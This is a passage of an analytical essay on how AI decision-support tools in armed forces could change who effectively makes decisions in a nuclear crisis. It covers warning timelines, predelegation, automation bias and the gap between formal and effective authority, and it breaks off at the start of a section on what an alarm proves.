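# How AI changes who makes military decisions, and what follows in a nuclear crisis

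## The claim, and how nuclear decisions are made

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, assess threats and propose actions to commanders. An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to describe a situation, predict events or recommend actions to a human, who then decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can find and attack a target without further human intervention. Nine states hold nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a crisis between two of them, a leader weighing nuclear use would rely partly on a picture of events put together by conventional sensors, staffs and networks.

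In June 2025 Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argued that military AI can affect the risk of nuclear war. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* traces the danger partly to AI's potential to alter "where, how and by whom critical military decisions are taken". The paper distinguishes three places where a state could put AI: the command and warning systems of its nuclear forces, the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons (Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously), and the rest of its armed forces. It deals with the third, so its claim, if correct, applies even where a state keeps AI out of its nuclear systems.

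They also describe a risk that has more to do with weapons than with decisions. AI could help conventional forces find and destroy mobile missile launchers, missile submarines or command posts, and so threaten a state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A leader who doubts that ability has a reason to use nuclear weapons early. In the near term, they expect large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure and smaller ones to become more exposed.

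In the body of their paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer write that decision-support tools "are altering" how, where and when commanders make tactical and operational decisions. In the conclusion, they write only that the tools have the potential to do this, and they replace "when" with "by whom". The claim about who decides has the least support, because they give no case of a decision that moved from one person or rank to another, and most of their detailed argument concerns what decision-makers see and how fast they must act.

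### Four changes inside one claim

The phrase bundles together at least four changes, and each needs its own test.

- Rank and place: a decision moves up or down the chain of command, or to another headquarters. Records of who approved a given kind of strike, before and after a tool arrived, would show it.
- People involved: the same commander decides, but different people stand behind the decision. Analysts may drop out, and engineers come in, since somebody chose the data from which the software learned.
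- Information and options: the same people work from a different picture, with other facts at the top of the screen and other courses of action on the list.
- Speed: decision time grows or shrinks. Decision time is the minutes or days a decision-maker has between learning of an event and the last moment at which a response is possible.

These changes don't have to happen together. A staff that uses software to finish its analysis an hour sooner could give its commander the extra hour to think or could strike an hour sooner, and the same person might sign the order in either case.

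Having a human in the process does not guarantee human control. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* reports that states generally agree that humans must keep control of nuclear decisions, but not on what that control consists of. At a minimum, it means that people, not machines, decide on the use of weapons. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that a person who is involved only at the end of an AI-based process may appear to have control without having it. Focusing on that last step also draws scrutiny away from earlier ones, such as data preparation. Chernavskikh and Palayer reach a similar view about nuclear decisions, expecting AI to do damage less by removing people than by "undermining the conditions needed to exercise human input".

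### What the software does

Chernavskikh and Palayer, following Bode, divide decision-support software into three kinds. Descriptive systems collect, organise and present data. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) gives the military example of software that combines data from many sensors into a live picture of operations. Predictive systems use patterns in past data to estimate what will happen next. Software that detects preparations for a missile launch in satellite images is predictive, because the officer who reads its output wants to know whether a launch will follow. Prescriptive systems compare possible responses to a threat and recommend one to the commander.

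Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that software that only describes a situation needs scrutiny, as does software that recommends actions, because layout, formatting and wording can push a reader towards an escalatory conclusion. An officer who opens a map and finds forty vehicles labelled "probably hostile" starts from a judgement that he did not make and may not think to question.

Software can accurately predict where a ballistic missile will land, because physics determines its path. It is worse at inferring thoughts and intentions from actions, and the course of a nuclear crisis depends largely on intentions. When an opponent moves its missile launchers out of their garrisons, the move could be a precaution, a signal or preparation for an attack, and the satellite image may look the same in all three cases.

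"AI" also covers both old and new techniques. Saltini notes that nuclear forces have used rule-based AI since the Cold War, for missile guidance and the logistics of launch orders. Programmers write the rules by hand, and the software works well with predictable inputs but badly in situations the rules don't cover. The newer concern is deep learning, in which a model learns correlations from large amounts of data. Its engineers mostly cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and the output is sometimes false but presented as certain.

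This opacity makes it harder to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Experiments have measured this bias in people. But opacity is only part of the cause. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that users who fully understand a system's logic may still lack the time to check its output.

### From sensor to order

Nuclear command and control is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) also includes the communications and warning systems that support that authority. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists the five functions that US doctrine places under command and control: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces after a decision. Popular accounts tend to show only the deciding.

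The American chain is the best documented. Knight-Boyle (2025) reconstructs it in *All the King's Weapons* from official papers and interviews. Those interviewed include General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear mission. The chain begins years before any alarm, when the president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons must achieve if deterrence fails. Officials turn the guidance into targets and strike plans, and lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The results go into the "black book", a set of ready options that stays near the president at all times. Planners revise the plans continually, for instance when Russia builds or dismantles a missile silo.

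The first step in a crisis is to detect a launch. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a ballistic missile's engines almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and send it to Strategic Command in Omaha, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning organisation in Colorado Springs.

The next step is warning assessment, which means judging whether a sensor warning shows a real attack. Early-warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command tell their commanders how confident they are that missiles are on the way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that the assessment in principle draws on two independent sources that work by different physics, such as infrared satellites and radar. A fault in one kind of sensor should therefore not be enough to convince anyone of an attack. But radar detects a missile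 later than a satellite does, and Knight-Boyle observes that a president under severe time pressure might order a launch before the second source reports.

If the warning still looks serious, officers convene an emergency conference. As Kehler describes it, advisers compare the warning with other intelligence, more senior people join, and the president comes in last and only if necessary. In a massive surprise attack, the head of Strategic Command or the duty officer in the Pentagon would probably bring in the president immediately. Some people with experience of the process have said that the first notice could be as informal as a call to the president's mobile phone, but Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that a formal procedure exists.

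When participants begin discussing strike options, the emergency conference becomes a "nuclear decision conference", with procedures for choosing, authenticating and passing on an order. The president can take an option from the black book, ask Strategic Command to prepare a new one, or wait. A separate Congressional Research Service briefing on launch authority cites analysts who estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to choose if the United States is to fire before the incoming missiles land. The president does not need anyone's agreement. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior officer, told Congress that he was in the chain of communication, not the chain of command.

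To order a launch, the president proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. The Pentagon command centre then sends Emergency Action Messages, the coded orders that tell missile crews and submarines to launch. Airborne command posts can take over if an attack destroys the centres on the ground.

The president alone holds the authority in this chain, but many other people select, assess and word the information before it reaches the president. Software that changed the work of an early-warning team, or of the planners who write the options, would change the president's decision without changing the president's authority.

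### The slower decisions of a regional war

The political scientist Peter Feaver, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, separates cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. The chain described above applies to the first kind, and much of the public argument about AI and nuclear weapons is about that kind too. But *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), a brief from the Union of Concerned Scientists, treats the need for an immediate launch decision as the exception and says that in most scenarios a leader would have time to consult.

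Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, start from what they call a growing consensus that nuclear war would most likely grow out of a local or regional conventional war. A leader in such a war would face several nuclear decisions, possibly in close succession:

1. Whether to bring nuclear weapons into the crisis through threats or signals, or to answer the other side's signals.
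2. Whether to cross the nuclear threshold with a limited strike.
3. Whether and how to respond if the opponent has made a limited strike.

The next decisions are whether to widen a limited exchange and whether to go to all-out nuclear war. Durkalec and colleagues expect leaders to deliberate whenever time allows, and to deliberate more when they have more time.

Longer deliberation also creates more opportunities for AI to influence the decision. Over days or weeks, a leader reads intelligence summaries, forecasts of the opponent's next step and staff papers that compare responses. An officer might prepare any of these with software that has no formal link to nuclear forces. Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, considers large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, an underestimated risk for this reason. Staff may use them for a non-nuclear purpose, and the output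 may pass into a broader assessment and then into nuclear planning without anyone recording its source.

Durkalec and colleagues argue that new technologies can improve or degrade a leader's grasp of the situation, and that the same combination of technologies might hasten nuclear use in one scenario and encourage restraint in another. They also doubt that technology alone would determine the outcome, because national leaders rarely base their decisions on technology and may act out of fear, humiliation or a wish for revenge.

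### Kinds of escalation

Chernavskikh and Palayer define nuclear escalation as the intensification or expansion of a conventional conflict past a threshold that at least one party regards as critical, up to the use of nuclear weapons. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, as when a government believes that a nuclear attack is imminent and strikes first. It is inadvertent when an intended act has an effect on the opponent that nobody foresaw, and accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act. These categories depend on intention, not on the quality of the information behind an act, so a software error could contribute to any of the three. For example, if software falsely forecast an attack and a government struck first in response, the escalation would be deliberate.

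Inadvertent escalation matters most for AI outside nuclear systems because conventional and nuclear forces are entangled, meaning that they share sensors, communications, bases or missiles. The United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. Russia's Iskander system fires short-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, sees such interactions increasing and finds that the risks have not been thoroughly explored in national policies or international forums.

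Suppose that, during a war in Europe, one side's software correctly predicts that an Iskander battery is about to fire. An officer approves a conventional strike on it. The battery held nuclear warheads, and Moscow interprets the strike as the start of a campaign against its nuclear forces. A human gave every order, and the software made no error. The SIPRI claim is that, in a case like this, AI made the strike more likely or weakened the check on it. Approval might have passed to a major who did not know that the battery had a nuclear role. The analyst who did know might no longer have been part of the process. The screen might have shown a target and a countdown but no note about warheads, or the officer might have had two minutes to ask about them instead of the twenty a predecessor had.

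### Who may order a launch, and how ready the weapons are

What happens after such a strike depends on which state is struck. Chernavskikh and Palayer write that leaders in France, Russia and the United States have sole authority to order nuclear use, while China may require the approval of a collective body. The difference is probably smaller in practice. Durkalec and colleagues judge that in every major nuclear power, a national leader would have to decide before anyone moved, brandished or used nuclear weapons. They judge that the same applies to delegating authority. A leader would therefore have to approve any predelegation, the practice of giving subordinates authority in advance to use weapons under stated conditions.

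*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) explains that every system for authorising nuclear use has two conflicting aims. Governments want to rule out accidental or unauthorised use, but they also want to be able to launch whenever they decide to, even under surprise attack. The United States leans towards the second aim. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, its system serves to remove obstacles to a presidential launch and was never meant to create a deliberative process.

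Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest that several layers of human authorisation could catch both technical failures and the biases that decision-support tools introduce. That seems right but incomplete, because the number of people matters less than their independence. Seven committee members who study the same AI-generated summary are all relying on one source. The American warning rule requires two sensors that work by different physics, and committee members would similarly need information from independent sources.

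Nuclear states differ in how ready their forces are at least as much as in who can order their use. Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before it lands. Russia and the United States keep forces ready to do this within minutes, while France has no such policy or capability. China and India declare that they will not use nuclear weapons first, and they typically store their warheads apart from the launchers in peacetime. Of the roughly 12,187 warheads in the world in January 2026, between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles, and nearly all of those were Russian or American, according to SIPRI figures reported in Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026).

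Stored warheads take longer to launch, and Chernavskikh and Palayer conclude that this lowers the risk that a miscalculation made worse by AI ends in nuclear use. Defenders of prompt launch, whose arguments the Congressional Research Service collects, dispute that it is inherently dangerous. They say that a president can always choose to wait and is unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a false alarm when there is no crisis, but less so during a regional war, when everyone expects an attack. Storage has limits too. It gives leaders hours to check a false alarm, but does little about a misreading that builds up over two weeks of conventional fighting, by which time the warheads may have left storage.

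### Why the evidence is indirect

No public study examines a nuclear crisis in which either side relied on tools like these. The available evidence is of six kinds, each with limits. Theory can show how a change in rank or speed would lead to escalation, and under which assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Past cases of automated warning and delegated authority involve real officers and real alarms, but older machines. Experiments and wargames test how people react to AI advice, though the stakes are imaginary and the participants are seldom heads of government. Simulations in which language models play the leaders show how those models choose, but a government that keeps a human in charge would not give them the choice. Systems now in use provide the most direct evidence about who decides, but the record of them comes from conventional operations. State documents set out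 what governments promise and buy, which may differ from what their staffs do in a crisis.

Saltini notes that most information on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) remains classified and that the systems differ from state to state, so outsiders can understand them only approximately. The systems are also complex. Shanahan judges that no current model or simulation can capture the whole of US nuclear command during a real crisis, and he calls exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient.

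Even a full record of a crisis could not show what a leader would have decided without the software. The participants might not be able to say either, because, as Shanahan warns, nuclear decision-makers may be unaware that AI has shaped their understanding of events.

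## Theory: how AI could move decisions between people and ranks

The fullest theory of how AI shifts military decisions between people comes from the economics of technology. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that armies that rely more on AI will also depend more on people, and that AI is not a simple substitute for human decision-makers. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action.

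Prediction here means filling in missing information from available data, so it includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting an attack. Judgement means deciding which outcomes are better, and by how much. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, illustrates the difference with a weather forecast. Software can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much a person dislikes getting wet compared with carrying an umbrella.

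When a good gets cheaper, people want more of what they use with it, as with bread and butter. Machine learning has made predictions easy to produce, so the data and judgement used with them become more valuable. An army that can produce a thousand predictions a day needs records to feed the software and people who can say what each prediction is for. Goldman and Grossman (2026) make a similar case about data in *From Data to Victory*. They argue that as powerful models spread to everyone, armed forces should compete over collecting data and over building and deploying models, instead of treating AI adoption as the race.

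### Launchers on the move

Suppose that two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war and one of them sees the other's mobile missile launchers leave their garrison. Its officers must decide whether the launchers are preparing to fire, and what to do about it. According to The New Republic, the United States has focused increasingly since 2014 on stopping missiles "left of launch", meaning before they fly, through air strikes, cyberattacks or sabotage.

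The data are satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted radio traffic and records of past exercises. The prediction is an estimated probability (p), say 80 per cent, that a launch will follow within hours. To decide whether to strike, somebody must also weigh the harm of striking launchers that were not going to fire (F) against the harm of sparing launchers that were (M). A strike does less expected harm than waiting only when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, so p has to exceed F / (F + M).

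If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent and the estimate supports a strike. Now suppose a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as the other error, because the opponent may take it for an attack on its nuclear forces, as in the Iskander example. The threshold rises to 90 per cent, and the same estimate supports waiting. This calculation leaves out a lot, including strikes that miss and the option of calling the other government. But it shows that F and M have to come from judgement, even if better software improves p.

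Better software also makes the question come up more often. An army that had nothing to decide because it kept losing sight of the launchers would have forty estimates to weigh every few hours if it could follow forty of them.

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data exists and how hard the judgement is. Machines can take over where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require hard judgements, so people and machines have to work together. People keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are sparse and judgements are hard. The risky combination is a clear goal with sparse data, because the machine pursues its goal using bad predictions. Their example is a weapon that fires on civilians or friendly troops.

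Judging whether a launcher is about to fire a nuclear weapon belongs with strategy and command, in the category where people do best. Armies have many images of launchers on exercise but none of a launcher about to fire a nuclear weapon in war. An officer in a hurry can still write a rule, for instance that any launcher with a raised missile counts as hostile. The rule makes the judgement look settled although the data are as sparse as before, which moves the task into the category where automation does the most damage.

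### Whether software can supply the judgement too

The theory assumes that prediction can be separated from judgement. An essay from CSIS, a Washington think tank, agrees that human involvement will matter more along the whole chain of command, but expects the line between prediction and judgement to blur into a continuum. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly describes AI as pushing elements of judgement deeper into the system. A commander usually sees a ranked list rather than a bare probability, and the ranking already reflects a judgement about what matters.

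Software could go further and imitate judgement. A model trained on a thousand of a commander's past approvals could predict what he would approve next, even if no one had stated his priorities. Lindsay counts programs that generate text as statistical prediction too, and holds that values remain a human matter. He is probably right that the values come from people, but people may not be the ones who apply them in a given case. A staff officer who forwards a ranked list unchanged has contributed no judgement of his own. For nuclear use there is no record of past approvals to learn from, so the ranking would have to come from exercises, rules or whatever text the model was trained on.

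Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, the economists who developed the underlying theory, show in a formal model that prediction and judgement are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". In complex environments, they find, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgement depends heavily on whether it makes automated decisions possible. Judgement is very hard in a nuclear crisis, since few leaders could say whether a mistaken strike is nine or nine hundred times worse than a missed launch. The claim that AI makes humans more important in war may therefore hold for an infantry company but not for a cabinet, whose members may fall back on a default that somebody else chose if they can't work out the payoffs.

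Even where the claim holds, it means only that an army needs judgement more, and the army may have no more of it than before.

### Up or down the chain of command

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that which way AI moves decisions depends mainly on whether somebody can specify the judgement in advance. If a commander can define exactly which conditions call for which action, one judgement covers many cases, and the organisation has a reason to concentrate decisions at the top. If he can't, each prediction calls for a new decision, and people throughout the organisation have to make it. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's comparison with medicine, some diagnoses lead to one standard treatment, which a software developer could write into the program, leaving the doctor little to add. Treatment for diabetes or depression varies from patient to patient, so the doctor has to choose.

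Seeing more of the battlefield gives leaders another reason to centralise decisions. Senior leaders have been able to intervene in tactical targeting for several decades, and software that condenses hundreds of feeds into one picture makes this easier. A president who fears escalation has good grounds to want to decide on the launcher strike himself. But he can examine only a handful of possible strikes in a day, and AI prediction produces far more. He will therefore look at the cases that his staff or the software flags, which gives them part of the decision.

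AI could decentralise decisions by putting analysis that once took a headquarters to produce on a junior officer's tablet. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect it to extend the reach of what General Charles Krulak called "the strategic corporal", a junior soldier whose actions have political consequences. That soldier would have to read the prediction, judge whether the data behind it were any good, decide whether acting on it served the mission, and repair the system when it encountered something new. Command posts also need to spread out to survive, a tactical need described in Military Strategy Magazine. A small post with few staff officers has more use for software that does their work, and it can carry on with machine advice if the enemy cuts its communications.

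A captain who has the headquarters' analysis still needs its permission to fire, which his superiors may withhold. A cut-off unit that follows its software also exercises little independent judgement, because it is applying priorities that somebody at headquarters or a contractor set months earlier. Although the decision has formally moved down the ranks, much of it was made in advance by people who knew nothing about this war.

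Several conditions push the same software towards one use or the other.

| Condition | Decisions move up when | Decisions move down when |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | leaders can say in advance what each case requires | cases differ too much for a rule |
| Communications | links survive and carry data both ways | jamming or attack isolates units |
| Volume and stakes | cases are few and politically costly | cases are many and individually minor |
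| Location of the software | one headquarters holds the data and the model | units run it on their own equipment |
| Trust in junior officers | superiors expect detailed obedience | superiors expect initiative |

How far commanders trust their subordinates may matter as much as the technology. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that NATO has made mission command its overarching philosophy. Under mission command, a superior states what he wants to achieve and lets the subordinate work out how. Prussian officers developed the idea in the nineteenth century, when battles had grown too large and fast for one man to direct. An army with this tradition could use AI to equip its junior officers, while an army that expects detailed obedience could use the same program to watch them. AI might therefore decentralise one side in a war and centralise the other.

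How much a government trusts its captains also depends on the stakes. It may let them act on their own initiative in an ordinary war but not when nuclear weapons could be used, because one captain's error could do too much harm. This suggests that authority would move up the ranks in a nuclear crisis, at least while communications still work.

Whether moving a decision makes escalation less likely depends on what the new decision-maker knows. In the Iskander example, moving approval down to a major was dangerous because he did not know the battery's nuclear role. Moving approval up can be dangerous too. If a brigade's intelligence officer has watched a battery for a year and recognises a routine drill, a commander above the brigade may not know the one fact that would have stopped the strike.

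Goldfarb and Lindsay expect decisions to move both up and down the chain of command at once, with political leaders drawn into tactics and corporals into politics. More people would then be able to block a decision, which could lead to paralysis or to bargaining over narrow interests. Because the theory allows for movement both ways, it is hard to refute for an army as a whole but easier to test one task at a time. It would count against the theory if an army wrote out complete rules for a task and still left each case to its junior officers.

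### People outside the chain of command

People have to define what the software predicts, when it does so and how to act on the result, and many of those who do this work have no command authority. Lindsay stresses that the work continues for as long as a system is in use.

People have to label past images of launchers as "preparing to fire" or "on exercise" and estimate how common each is. In an invented example, the software flags 95 per cent of real launch preparations and, by mistake, 5 per cent of harmless movements. If one movement in fifty precedes a launch, a flag means a launch about 28 per cent of the time. If an analyst decides that the war has raised the rate to one in five, the same flag means a launch about 83 per cent of the time. A commander who considers the two errors equally bad would hold fire in the first case and strike in the second, although the launcher, camera and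 software are the same. He may never learn that an analyst had to choose between the two rates.

Engineers also choose how probable a launch must be before the screen shows an alert. They may be thinking mainly of the operators, who stop paying attention if there are too many alerts. In principle, an alert is meant only to prompt a closer look. But if officers get used to striking whatever the system flags, the alert threshold becomes the threshold for striking, and an engineer has in effect set the ratio of F to M.

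A commander may choose from a menu of options that others wrote. If a screen offers "strike", "jam" and "keep watching", he can still warn the other government, but he has to think of that himself. Language models can now draft such menus. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's language model that Scale AI adapted for military use, among the tools intended to generate courses of action for US planners. Plans are also harder to check than identifications, because there is no known right plan for a crisis that has not happened before. According to a paper from the US Army War College, when software identifies an enemy vehicle, operators can in principle verify the answer and retrain the model if it was wrong, but generative systems for intelligence analysis and planning pose a different problem.

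The supplier of a model decides what it learns from, how it behaves by default and how much the customer may inspect. An update could change the order in which options appear even if no officer has changed the doctrine. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that an AI agent, software that searches for information on its own, gains decision rights because its choice of sources determines what information the commander has to reason with. Often the organisation never explicitly decides to give the agent those rights. An agent might search the satellite archive for the launchers' movements and skip the file in which an informant describes them as a routine rotation.

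Staffs have always influenced decisions they had no authority to make. The officers who prepare the American president's book of strike options, for example, can't order a launch. A contractor who labels images has no plan for the crisis and no means of steering it, but his influence differs from a staff officer's in two ways. First, a commander can ask a staff officer why he left something out, but can't ask a labeller whose contract ended two years ago. Second, ten intelligence officers would make different mistakes, while one labelling convention produces the same mistake on every screen. Pfaff (2026) describes AI as redistributing cognition among people, data, models, interfaces and institutions, and therefore proposes evaluating the whole arrangement rather than the program alone.

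Armies could take some of this influence back. A commander can set the alert threshold himself, and his staff can change the assumed launch rate to see whether the recommendation changes. Both take time and people who understand the software, and a headquarters that adopted AI to reduce staff may have few such people.

### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the right to give an order, while effective authority is influence over which order is given. A leader can keep full formal authority and still lose much of their effective authority.

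Suppose only the president may approve strikes on the launchers. The software ranks forty of them and flags six. The staff drop two because they are unsure of the location, and the president receives a one-page brief requesting approval for strikes on the other four, described as preparing to fire. He has twenty minutes to decide. He can refuse, but other people have already decided that the question is about strikes, what counts as preparing, which launchers he hears about and how long he has. He doesn't know that the brief is based on an assumed launch rate of one in five, so he has no reason to ask about it.

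Refusing an AI's recommendation can also expose a person to blame. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that operators answer personally if they override the system and the override goes wrong, but can blame the AI if they accept a bad recommendation. Superiors add to the pressure to accept when they judge staff by how many recommendations they approve. The argument fits junior operators best. A head of government has no superior to please, but if he ignored the software's prediction of an attack and the attack came, he would have to explain his decision to the public.

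A leader can also reject the question, and presidents have their own beliefs and can telephone foreign counterparts. A leader keeps more effective authority if they have time, at least one source of information that doesn't pass through the same software, and a staff willing to redo the work. The ordinary choices of analysts, engineers and staff officers are enough to take that authority away, even if none of them wants to influence the president. Military Strategy Magazine reports speculation about a more extreme possibility, that commanders may become the agents of advanced AI systems and carry out strategies they cannot understand.

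This makes it harder to check the claim that AI changes "by whom" decisions are taken. To see whether effective authority had moved, a researcher would need to know which options someone deleted and which alerts never appeared, as well as who approved each strike.

### The always/never problem

States want their nuclear weapons to always work on a legitimate order and never work without one. Political scientists call the conflict between these goals the "always/never problem". Codes and two-person rules make unauthorised use harder, but they can also stop a crew from firing after an attack has killed the people who hold the codes. Predelegation, which gives commanders authority to fire in advance, lets the crew fire in that case but also gives more people the power to start a nuclear war.

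Predelegation is attractive because states fear losing their headquarters. Let q be the probability that an attack kills or isolates the leaders before they can give an order, and V the value the state places on being able to retaliate anyway. Let u be the added probability that a subordinate with advance authority launches by mistake or without good cause, and H the harm if that happens. Predelegation looks worthwhile when q × V exceeds u × H. Governments can only guess at these quantities. Retaliation would not bring back a destroyed country, so most of V comes from convincing the opponent beforehand that killing the leadership would not prevent a response.

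The probability q is highest for a state with few command posts and a nuclear-armed neighbour. SIPRI notes that short flight times between neighbours such as India and Pakistan leave less time to decide. If AI made conventional reconnaissance better at finding command posts, q could rise further. The weaker state might then predelegate in response to a tool its opponent meant for conventional war.

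A crisis also raises u, because isolated officers who expect an attack are more likely to believe that one has come. Decision-support software might help them. A missile crew that has lost contact needs to know whether a transmitter has failed or the capital has been destroyed, and a program that combined seismic readings, radio traffic and news broadcasts could make a better guess than the crew. But the crew would rely on the program when data were scarcest, and every isolated crew using it could make the same error. Leaders who believe the software has made delegation safe may also delegate sooner and to more people.

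A leader who trusts his engineers more than his officers can automate the launch decision instead of predelegating it. Predelegation leaves the final judgement to a person on the spot, whereas with an automatic system the leader must decide beforehand that it will launch if the headquarters is silent and nuclear weapons have exploded on national territory. The best-known system close to this is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which is partly automated. In one respect this is extreme centralisation, since the leader's judgement would govern even after his death. Under Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme it is also risky, because it combines a clear goal with sparse data. No state has records of a nuclear attack on its own capital from which software could learn.

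Lindsay revives an objection that the computer scientist David Parnas made in 1985, when he explained why he had resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated defence against ballistic missiles. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable because programmers keep repairing it in the field, and he mentioned programmers flown by helicopter to Navy ships. A missile defence would have to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, against weapons whose behaviour its designers could not know, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions beforehand. His point about testing still holds for an automatic launch system, which would also meet its first real case without a rehearsal. But such a system would have an easier task, since detecting a nuclear explosion is easier than telling warheads from decoys, and machine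 learning copes better with messy inputs than the hand-written programs Parnas was writing about.

If better communications mean leaders can expect to reach their forces during an attack, q falls, and leaders can keep the authority to themselves for longer. AI might help by rerouting messages around damaged links. Forces that can survive a first strike have a similar effect, because a leader who could still retaliate afterwards has less reason to delegate authority beforehand.

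Better communications reduce the need to delegate launch authority in advance only if the leader believes the network will survive, and an opponent has a strong reason to attack a network on which the whole force depends. If conventional units share the network, the opponent may attack it for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons and still cut the leader off from the nuclear force. A leader could keep authority in peacetime and delegate only when the links began to fail, but he would then be choosing whom to trust in the middle of a war, and the other side might notice the preparations. The state also needs a line of succession in case the leader is killed, and a way for crews to recognise the successor's order. Even a government with excellent communications might delegate in advance if it believed the other side could find and kill everyone authorised to order a launch.

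## Theory: from faster decisions to escalation

A land-based missile fired from Russia takes roughly half an hour to reach the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) divides that half hour into steps, assuming that the president intends to fire back before the warheads land.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' exhaust |
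| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command describes the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order, and the Pentagon sends it out |
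| 20–22 | Crews check the order and prepare their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

On this schedule the president has about seven minutes to deliberate. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, while a brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates up to twelve. Nobody has tried the procedure against a real attack, so the estimates rest on assumptions about how quickly officers would assess the warning and crews would fire.

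The complaint that this is too little time is much older than the current interest in AI. A Carter administration critique, published by the National Security Archive (2019), accepted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but held that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

### Who gets the saved minutes

Suppose software saves three minutes of warning assessment. This is a generous assumption, because in Blair's account warning teams take only three minutes from the first detection to their first report. Some of the saving would therefore have to come from the calls and briefings that follow.

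If the leader gets the three extra minutes, he has ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven, from minute 7 to minute 17. On Lewis's estimate, his time would at least double. Software can't speed up the radars, though, so the extra minutes would come before the second source reports. They could still be useful, because three minutes might be enough to find the secretary of state. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the conference in time, in both exercises and real events.

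Commanders might instead use the saved minutes to launch earlier. The president would still have seven minutes, but he would give his order at about minute 14, and the last land-based missile would leave its silo at minute 24. Planners have a reason to want this, because in Blair's schedule the last missiles leave just as the first Russian warheads may be landing. Launching earlier would make the missiles safer, but the radars may not have confirmed the attack by minute 14, and the president would lose some of the time in which a false alarm could be discovered.

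The opponent could also cancel the gain in time. A Russian planner who believed that the Americans could now launch faster might station submarines nearer the American coast, so that the first warheads arrived three minutes earlier. The president would again have seven minutes, and would now depend on the software to get them. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) warns of this kind of competition, in which fear of lagging behind competitors' AI might push the five established nuclear powers to adopt it. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, says that a rush to automate could leave leaders less time to decide, and wants states to use AI to give them more.

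Which of these outcomes follows depends on government policy as well as the software. A government could forbid anyone to request a launch order before the radar data arrived, to give its leader the extra minutes, or it could tell officers to ask as early as possible if it worried more about losing its missiles.

Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, think a president would most likely face an urgent decision after an opponent had used a nuclear weapon in a regional war. The president would feel pressure to respond within hours or a few days, while allies wavered and the opponent dug in, but would have no clear deadline. Getting a warning three minutes sooner would help very little, but a staff that could prepare sound options in two hours instead of twelve might help a great deal.

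Chambers and colleagues also treat time as only a means to better decisions, since a leader with plenty of time can still decide badly because of bad assumptions, groupthink or too much information.

### What an alarm proves

Extra minutes help most if the leader can learn something in them. An example with invented numbers shows how much he could learn.

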